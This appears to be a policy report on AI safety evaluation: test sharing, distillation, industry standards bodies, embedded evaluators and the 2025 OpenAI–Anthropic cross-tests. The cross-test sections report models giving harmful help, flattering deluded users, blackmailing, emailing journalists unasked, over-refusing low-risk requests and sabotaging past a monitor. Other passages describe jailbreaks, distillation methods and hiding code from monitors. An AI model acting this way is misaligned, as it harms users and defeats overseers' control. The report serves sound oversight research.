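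Frequently replacing tests makes results hard to compare, even within one company. OpenAI warns that safety benchmark scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Models probably recognise a widely known test more easily than a new one, but keeping tests private has not stopped them from suspecting that they are being evaluated. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI and Google also saw more signs of it in their latest models.

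Much of this argument applies to sharing questions rather than methods. OpenAI has published its idea of holding back an attacker, and Google could train two attackers itself and hold one back. Anthropic could collect its own unpublished experiments without seeing OpenAI's 21. The companies would use the same methods with different material, and none could train on another's questions.

A neutral party could hold one set of questions and run it on every developer's models, so that results can be compared directly. But the questions usually have to pass through the developer's computers to reach the model, so the developer would have to promise not to record them or let the neutral party run a copy of the model on separate machines. The neutral party would still need to replace questions regularly.

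### Questions too dangerous to circulate

Sharing test questions about biological weapons could help attackers, a risk that tests of programming or mathematics mostly avoid. A good question may reveal which step defeats most attackers, and the marking scheme may explain how to get past it. Even a list of wrong answers could save an attacker some failed experiments. Developers therefore have a strong case for keeping such material among a few trusted people, regardless of any effect on the test's value.

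It is less clear that separate development keeps the material safer. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous set of questions has a 2% chance of leaking it each year. With six companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, whether they share one set or each write their own equally dangerous set. If a single neutral organisation held the only set, the chance would be 2%. This calculation assumes that the organisations are equally careful and that their leaks are independent, but a pooled collection would be a more attractive target.

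Developers can also make some tests safer to share by replacing dangerous organisms with harmless ones. In Sequitur's test, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation, and Anthropic's participants worked on viruses that infect bacteria. But success with a harmless organism may not carry over to a dangerous one. It may also understate the danger if the dangerous organism is easier to work with, so the most realistic tests are likely to remain the hardest to share.

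Developers can share a good deal about their tests without sharing the test questions. The Frontier Model Forum has published separate briefs on types of AI-biology evaluation, on how much detail to report to which readers, and on biosafety thresholds. Companies could use these briefs to describe their tests in the same terms and agree on what counts as a worrying result, while each kept its own questions private.

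### Fitting the test to the product

Safeguard tests depend heavily on the product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A safeguard test therefore has to treat them as separate systems, even though a capability evaluation could treat them as one.

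A test that a rival designed for its own chatbot would also give unreliable results on Fable because of Fable's safeguards. When Fable blocks a risky request, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests. A rival's grader that checked only for a refusal or a helpful answer might score Opus's answer as Fable's. Anthropic also changes the safeguards between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust.

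Alignment evaluations can depend just as closely on the product. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are useful because they resemble the work the model will do, but they also record OpenAI's internal work, so the company is unlikely to share them with a competitor such as Google.

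Even a capability evaluation may partly reflect the product as well as the model. Some teams in Anthropic's biology exercise reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular product features and tools. Those teams might have scored higher if they had used the same model through different software.

Even so, an outsider can fit a test to a product if the developer cooperates. OpenAI gave SecureBio the same model with several combinations of safeguards, which let SecureBio identify the layer that had failed. Rivals can also share a test design and let each company supply the details. For example, any developer with a programming agent could rerun a sample of its own past tasks and count serious violations, as OpenAI did. The totals would not be comparable, because the companies do different work and may define a violation differently, but each company would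 learn something about its own model. Developers therefore have good reason to adapt tests to their products themselves, but less reason to invent every test alone, particularly tests of scientific knowledge, where any model can be given the same questions.

### Trade secrets and distillation

Some tests contain information a company would want to protect even if it had no worries about contamination or weapons. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from difficult user conversations that its existing models handled badly. A rival that received these conversations would learn where OpenAI's products fail and might see how its customers use them. OpenAI could share the categories and scoring rules without the conversations, but the rival would then have to find its own hard cases.

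A rival allowed to test a model could also use the model's answers to train a model of its own. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" and learns to reproduce its abilities at much lower cost. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) distinguishes this practice from adversarial distillation, which is often covert and often breaches the developer's terms.

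The most valuable outputs are often the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. A student that sees only final answers has to work out how to reach them, while a student that sees the reasoning can imitate it step by step. Companies usually hide the full reasoning from users for this reason among others, and the FMF describes several ways in which attackers try to recover it:

- They ask the model to show its reasoning on difficult problems, then collect large numbers of questions, answers and reasoning steps as training data.
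- They give the model a draft chain of reasoning and ask it to criticise and improve it. The corrections reveal how the model approaches a problem.
- They ask the model to grade another model's answer and explain the grade in full. The explanation reveals its criteria, how it identifies errors, and how it weighs different factors.

An attacker can also train the student without using the teacher's hidden reasoning. One way is to collect the teacher's answers to carefully chosen prompts and train the student on them. Another is to train a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then reward the student when the third model fails. In both cases, how much the student learns depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

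A student model tends not to inherit its teacher model's safeguards, because a student trained on programming answers may become good at programming without being trained on the teacher's responses to requests for malicious software. Meserole told Congress that if the student's developer then releases it openly, attackers can use its abilities without safeguards.

A thorough safety evaluation looks a lot like distillation. A rival's evaluators would send many hard science and programming problems, ask for the model's reasoning, and perhaps request a version that refuses less often. They might also use the model as a grader and ask it to justify its decisions. The FMF says that every technique it describes has harmless uses, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. A developer watching the traffic could not easily tell whether its rival was testing the model for deception or collecting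 training data.

Developers have reason to take the risk of distillation seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI have both identified the Chinese company DeepSeek as carrying out distillation attacks, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. American companies do not fully trust one another either, and Anthropic has previously withdrawn OpenAI's access to its models. But distillation has also led rivals to cooperate. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reported that in April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would share information through the FMF about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology.

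Defences against copying can make safety testing worse. If a developer hides its model's reasoning from outsiders, it also hides evidence that the model suspected a test or was planning to deceive. Apollo relied on such reasoning in its test of GPT-5.5. An evaluator who receives only final answers could judge a model honest when its reasoning would have suggested otherwise.

Developers can limit the risk without refusing all access. An evaluation of a few hundred questions gives a rival far less training material than collecting outputs over a long period, so the two companies could agree to cap the number of questions and forbid training on the results. If they do not trust each other enough for that, a neutral evaluator could see the reasoning, run the tests and share only scores and descriptions of failures. The rival would learn what went wrong without receiving the outputs it would need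 to copy the model.

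## The case for common standards and outside evaluators

A neutral evaluator could ask every developer's model the same questions without giving any company a rival's outputs. People who want this usually have one of two complaints. Some object that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose their own tests and thresholds, and want a single industry body to set common ones. Others object that developers judge their own models, and want testers whom the developers do not control. A company could satisfy only the first group by running an agreed industry test with its own staff, or only the second by letting outsiders test whatever they think most important.

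### The plan for an industry standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made the best-known proposal for a common body, a new American organisation that would test frontier models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he thought it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

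FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The firms fund it, but the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In an AI version, every frontier developer would pay fees, submit its models to the same tests, and face a penalty for releasing one that failed. The industry would also provide expertise, and the law would stop a developer from leaving when it disliked a result.

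The idea gained support in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and Hassabis endorsed the essay, linking to his own proposal. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their working name for the body was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

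The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. SAFA would therefore have industry backing, as FINRA does, but not the legal power that FINRA has over brokers.

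SAFA, as 李 describes it, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. This last task could be particularly useful, since OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CB-2" currently describe different biological abilities. If both companies had to report against one definition, readers could at least tell whether they had reached the same conclusion about the same danger. Common reporting rules would also help, because two developers' incident counts are hard to compare if only one includes near-misses.

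Accreditation would give auditors a recognised qualification, but the people best able to design it may run organisations that need to be accredited. The working group's possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes became an adviser, SAFA would need to keep her out of any decision on METR's accreditation.

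The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, already evaluates frontier models, but some members doubted that it had enough resources, and some wanted SAFA to add its own tests. This matters because even if a written standard specified one version of SecureBio's virology test, each company could still choose the prompts, tools and computing budget. If SAFA ran the test, one team would make those choices for every model, and the scores would be much easier to compare.

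Running tests would also be far more expensive and more intrusive. SAFA would need access to unreleased models, secure storage for dangerous questions, and staff who could elicit a model's abilities as well as its developer can. Testing by SAFA could also give all three companies the same blind spots if they stopped developing their own tests. SAFA should probably run a small set of common tests as a minimum, with each developer adding others that suit its products.

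SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and no confirmed announcement from the companies supports claims that it launched in October. When the signatories of a separate White House agreement met on 3 December, they chose to coordinate through the existing Frontier Model Forum, which would be surprising if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a working standards body.

The companies also haven't said how SAFA would enforce its rules. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop doing business with the public, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. SAFA could publish a failed test or withdraw its approval, which might be enough if large customers or insurers required approval before buying or covering a model. Without such pressure, the rules would be weakest when a company most wanted to break them, such as just before a profitable launch.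 Stan notes that Bill Gates and others said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

### Whether common standards protect the largest companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a September blog post quoted by The Straits Times that the dispute was about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

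His concern has an economic basis, because much of the cost of a safety test does not depend on the developer's size. Suppose a common standard requires a testing programme that costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. The large developers would also have helped to write the standard, so they would probably already have most of the necessary staff and software. They could gain an advantage over smaller rivals even if every requirement were sensible.

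Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and modify it. They then can't screen users' requests or close a criminal's account, and users may be able to train the model to stop refusing. If a standard required these controls of every model, no open-weight model could pass, including those too weak to cause serious harm. But the lack of control after release is dangerous for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and a standard would be defective if it left this danger out to be fair to the developer.

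SAFA's planners seem to have tried to limit the burden by setting a capability threshold. According to 李, they did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but SAFA's rules could later apply to any whose models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine when that happens. This spares smaller companies the burden for now, but three of their competitors would decide when the rules start to apply to them. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

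Meta's objection is broader. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. This would preserve a variety of testing methods, but outsiders would be unable to compare the results. Huang disputes the need for urgency. He said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science" and that it was irresponsible to make them. Both men have commercial reasons for their positions, as do Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for theirs. Meta's rivals would be setting the standards, and a slower industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

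The incumbency objection is mostly about who controls SAFA, so governance changes could answer much of it. SAFA could give a majority of its board seats to people from outside the three companies, publish draft standards for comment, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. It could also exempt models that do poorly on a cheap initial test. These changes would not satisfy someone who, like Zuckerberg, opposes any common body. But the objection gives little reason to prefer the present situation, in which the same three companies set their own thresholds and Cohere has no say in them either.

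### Government evaluators

A government body such as CAISI can test models without depending on the developers for its budget. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first made in 2024. CAISI can evaluate the five companies' models before and after release, and carry out related research. Because it can test competitors' models, it could notice that the same attack works on all of them even if none of the companies had told the others.

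CAISI still depends on politics. Its new director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days. The Commerce Department said it had rewritten the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so rival developers and the public can't learn from its tests, though the government may. According to Axios, the agreements give CAISI access to models but not the power to stop a release.

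Even a well-resourced government evaluator needs the developer's cooperation. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious attack. But UK AISI could not properly test that version itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked.

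### Putting outside evaluators inside the company

A test shortly before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which, as training progressed, models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users had asked for. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may find such a tendency but can't easily tell which part of training produced it. Some evaluators therefore want to work inside the developer for months, with access to training records and the staff who made the decisions.

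In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that later that month OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR were already well known for testing frontier models. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

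| | What it will test | What it may see | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, then possibly OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
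| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations are good enough | A handful of models with their full reasoning, plus selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the third claim requires inside access, because outsiders do not normally see how a company uses its own models. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons,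 to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. It has more control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which forbid it to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish only the refusal and an explanation of how the refusal limited its conclusions.

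METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. It can decide what to look for and how to provoke bad behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it will not see failures that occurred only in other runs. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had asked for in October, when METR argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The second assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitors catch dangerous behaviour, was still under discussion in November.

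Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December, is the one most directly concerned with testing methods. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. They can also try some of their own tests on the same models. An outside assessment of one company's methods could help the others if it describes the flaws in enough detail for them to check their own tests.

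Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the restrictions. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and sees the report before publication. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

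The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could be more serious than the redactions. If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, the model would remain internal, and Transluce could not tell the public what it had found. Other developers might be training similar models and would benefit from the warning. The board committee would see the findings, but it has no obvious reason to pass them to Google or Anthropic.

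Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find and correct the causes of unwanted behaviour, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps correct a model is poorly placed to judge whether the correction succeeded.

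### How far this falls short of employee-like access

Several researchers complained that the agreements did not deliver what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety employee OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

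OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz credits the company for inviting credible evaluators when nobody had forced it to, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

Some restrictions threaten independence more than others. A company has good reason to check the backgrounds of people who will handle unreleased models and to remove a working jailbreak from a public report, but much less reason to choose which employees may describe its safety problems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. Different terms also make the results harder to combine. If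 METR finds a failure in one training run and Apollo finds nothing in another, the difference may come from the models, the methods or what OpenAI let each team see.

In mid-September Anthropic announced a partnership with a different kind of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose embedded staff will have employee-like access. NPR described it as the first such arrangement in the field. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report could hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. The companies did not address this conflict in their press releases.

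On the announced terms, Anthropic offers its evaluators broader access, while OpenAI offers less access to several evaluators that have more experience testing frontier models. An evaluator with both Accenture's access and METR's experience would be better than either. One that worked inside both companies would be better still, because it could compare their alignment evaluations directly. Each developer would need assurance that its secrets would not reach the other through the evaluator's staff. The evaluator could perhaps provide this by using separate teams that share only descriptions of failures.

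### Dependence on access, time and money

Even an unpaid evaluator may lose access to a developer's next model if it offends the developer. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies. Such connections are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide and people often gain the necessary expertise by working at a developer.

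Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio agreed to spend five working days on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but received four, so it had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. With so little time, evaluators will tend to rerun existing tests instead of developing new ones for the model's new abilities. This weakens one of the main arguments for using outsiders, that they think of things the developer missed.

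Developers often control publication too. METR (2026) discloses that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. When METR earlier reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to delete one reference to an unpublished draft. METR (2025) says that it did so without changing its conclusions. But the deleted passage concerned how OpenAI had responded to a request for clear criteria on its safety thresholds, and a competitor or regulator might have wanted that information.

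The same project shows why outside review can be worthwhile despite these restrictions. METR checked OpenAI's method and recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why. Other developers could use those explanations to improve their own tests without seeing confidential material. Outside testing also carries some risk, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in August after models exceeded the intended limits of evaluations at two testing partners. Better standards for running tests safely would therefore help both evaluators and the companies that hire them.

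Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that evaluators will stay in a weak position until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. He says the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. A common funding body could remove part of the problem sooner. If developers paid fees to SAFA, and SAFA chose and paid the evaluators, a company could not replace an evaluator that had embarrassed it. But the evaluator would still need access to the company's next model, so SAFA's members would have to promise access to whichever evaluator SAFA chose.

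### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, which National Law Review describes as a familiar arrangement from banking and other regulated industries:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into other systems in unintended ways.
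2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and ensures that somebody acts on them.

Suppose a model learns to hide malicious code from the program that monitors it. The first layer should detect the code. If it fails, the internal team might find the gap by planting similar code as an exercise. The external auditor might try a method nobody inside the company had thought of, and the board committee could insist on a repair even if it delayed a launch. The layers help only if they fail for different reasons, so an auditor that just reran the internal team's exercises would add little.

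The Accord lets each company design its own controls and hire its own auditor, which makes it less surprising that Meta and Nvidia signed despite their leaders' opposition to new AI rules. It calls for outside evaluation but sets no common tests. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods an auditor must use, or whether anyone must publish the results. Two companies could therefore each announce a successful audit after very different examinations.

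Administration officials and the signatories agreed on a timetable on 3 December. According to Reuters, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. They also stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported, and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, although xAI and Nvidia were not members in June.

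Under the timetable, companies hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and no date has emerged for common auditing standards. An auditor hired in December could help improve the controls but would have no agreed measure for judging whether they were adequate. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until then, a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but the Accord itself provides no legal way to make it comply.

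## What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, an arrangement called cross-testing. The tester trains similar models itself, so it has expertise that many outside evaluators lack, but as a competitor it also has an interest in the result. Both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own. Both companies have since replaced all the models involved, so the scores are not a guide to current products.

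### How the companies set up the exercise

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Instruction hierarchy, jailbreaking, hallucination, scheming |
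| Claude's reasoning | Off in the main audit | On in most tests |

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters would not block the test questions. The results therefore describe the models, not products such as ChatGPT, which could add further instructions and filters. Both companies wanted to learn how the models tended to behave in difficult, artificial situations, but did not try to estimate how often such situations arise in real use.

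OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered directly. The Claude models could do either. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it at length in its report, but Anthropic had to leave out every evaluation that required access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its testing tools did not work well with the API that o3-pro used.

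### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's largest test was an automated audit. Bowman and colleagues gave 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore, to an AI agent built from a version of Claude Opus 4 that did not refuse requests. The agent played the user and invented the setting, including files and tools, while the model under test responded. Another copy of Opus 4 graded the conversations, usually without knowing which model had taken part. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The researchers warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of 250 situations, but said that clear differences between models generally reflected real differences in behaviour.

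GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) encouraged cooperation, both often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including ones about terrorist attacks, drugs and spyware. A simple request was usually enough. In a less extreme case, GPT-4.1 played an adviser at a wealth management firm that wanted more income from fees. It proposed that a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility put 55% of her money in shares and similar holdings, including cryptocurrency funds, and 30% in other high-fee investments. This would have raised the firm's annual fees from about 0.97% of her savings to around 3%. Claude Opus 4 behaved similarly in many of the tests but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

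The models were occasionally too cautious. The grader also looked for refusals of low-risk requests and found clear examples in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. In one example, o3 was supposed to be helping a security team but refused even to review a requirements document.

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree, and even o3 sometimes failed. The worst cases involved users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Typically the model first disagreed and suggested that the user seek help, but after the user ignored this for a few turns, it started to encourage the delusion. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. A test that stopped after one or two replies would have recorded only the model's initial good advice.

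All the models occasionally acted as whistleblowers, Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When the board tried to reverse its changes, GPT-4.1 emailed journalists. Nobody had told it to, but the auditing agent had left a file of press contacts where GPT-4.1 would find it. Bowman and colleagues considered the behaviour worrying mainly because a model could misjudge the evidence or believe a false story.

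The audit worked badly for self-preservation and strategic deception. The agent often failed to set up these complicated situations as intended, and the grader lost track of the consequences of the model's actions, so Anthropic published no scores for either. It relied instead on a few scenarios its researchers wrote by hand, in which a model could, for example, blackmail somebody. In these, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. But Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their percentages are not comparable with those for the other models. Models that did not choose blackmail also often misbehaved in other ways. Anthropic therefore treated the results as proof that such behaviour was possible, not as a measure of how common it was.

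Another test, SHADE-Arena, measured models' ability to commit sabotage rather than their inclination to. The model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a second model noticing the harmful one. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, but they were also better at the ordinary tasks, at least with Anthropic's software. To separate the two skills, the researchers divided each model's success rate on the harmful tasks by its rate on the ordinary ones. A model that completed 60% of the ordinary tasks and 15% of the harmful ones would have the same ratio, one quarter, as a model that completed 20% and 5%, and neither would be unusually good at hiding. After this adjustment, most of the difference between the two companies' models disappeared. OpenAI's o3 was worse at sabotage than its general ability suggested, and its o4-mini was better.

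Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, and that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models or better. But o3 did no better than the Claude models when Anthropic tested them with a second automated auditor, run by Sonnet 4. This auditor chose its own lines of attack and mostly tried many short conversations. Over 50 runs per model, it found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse than Claude.

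### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

Claude did best on tests of the instruction hierarchy, which requires a model to follow its built-in rules first, then the business deploying it, then the user. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on a test in which the user tried to extract a password from the system prompt. On a harder version with a secret phrase, Claude matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models. It also did better than o3 when users tried over several turns to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

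Claude did less well at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. The reasoning models from both companies resisted most attempts, though each failed on at least a few, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed considerably more often.

In a milder test, each model had to act as a maths tutor and guide the student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did extremely well, beating Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. One prompt worked on all but one of the models, and seven others worked on none. OpenAI left out the "developer message" that its models normally accept in addition to the system prompt, because Claude had no equivalent. With that message restored, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

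The companies' models differed most in hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. OpenAI asked the models for details about real people and for short factual answers, without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but also gave far fewer correct answers. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as Claude, along with more false ones. GPT-4o, an older and simpler model, did best on those questions.

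Refusing more often did not make the remaining answers more reliable. On music questions, Opus 4 refused 62% of the time and got half of its answers right. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time and got only a quarter of its answers right. Out of 100 such questions, Opus would give about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and Sonnet about 5 right and 14 wrong.

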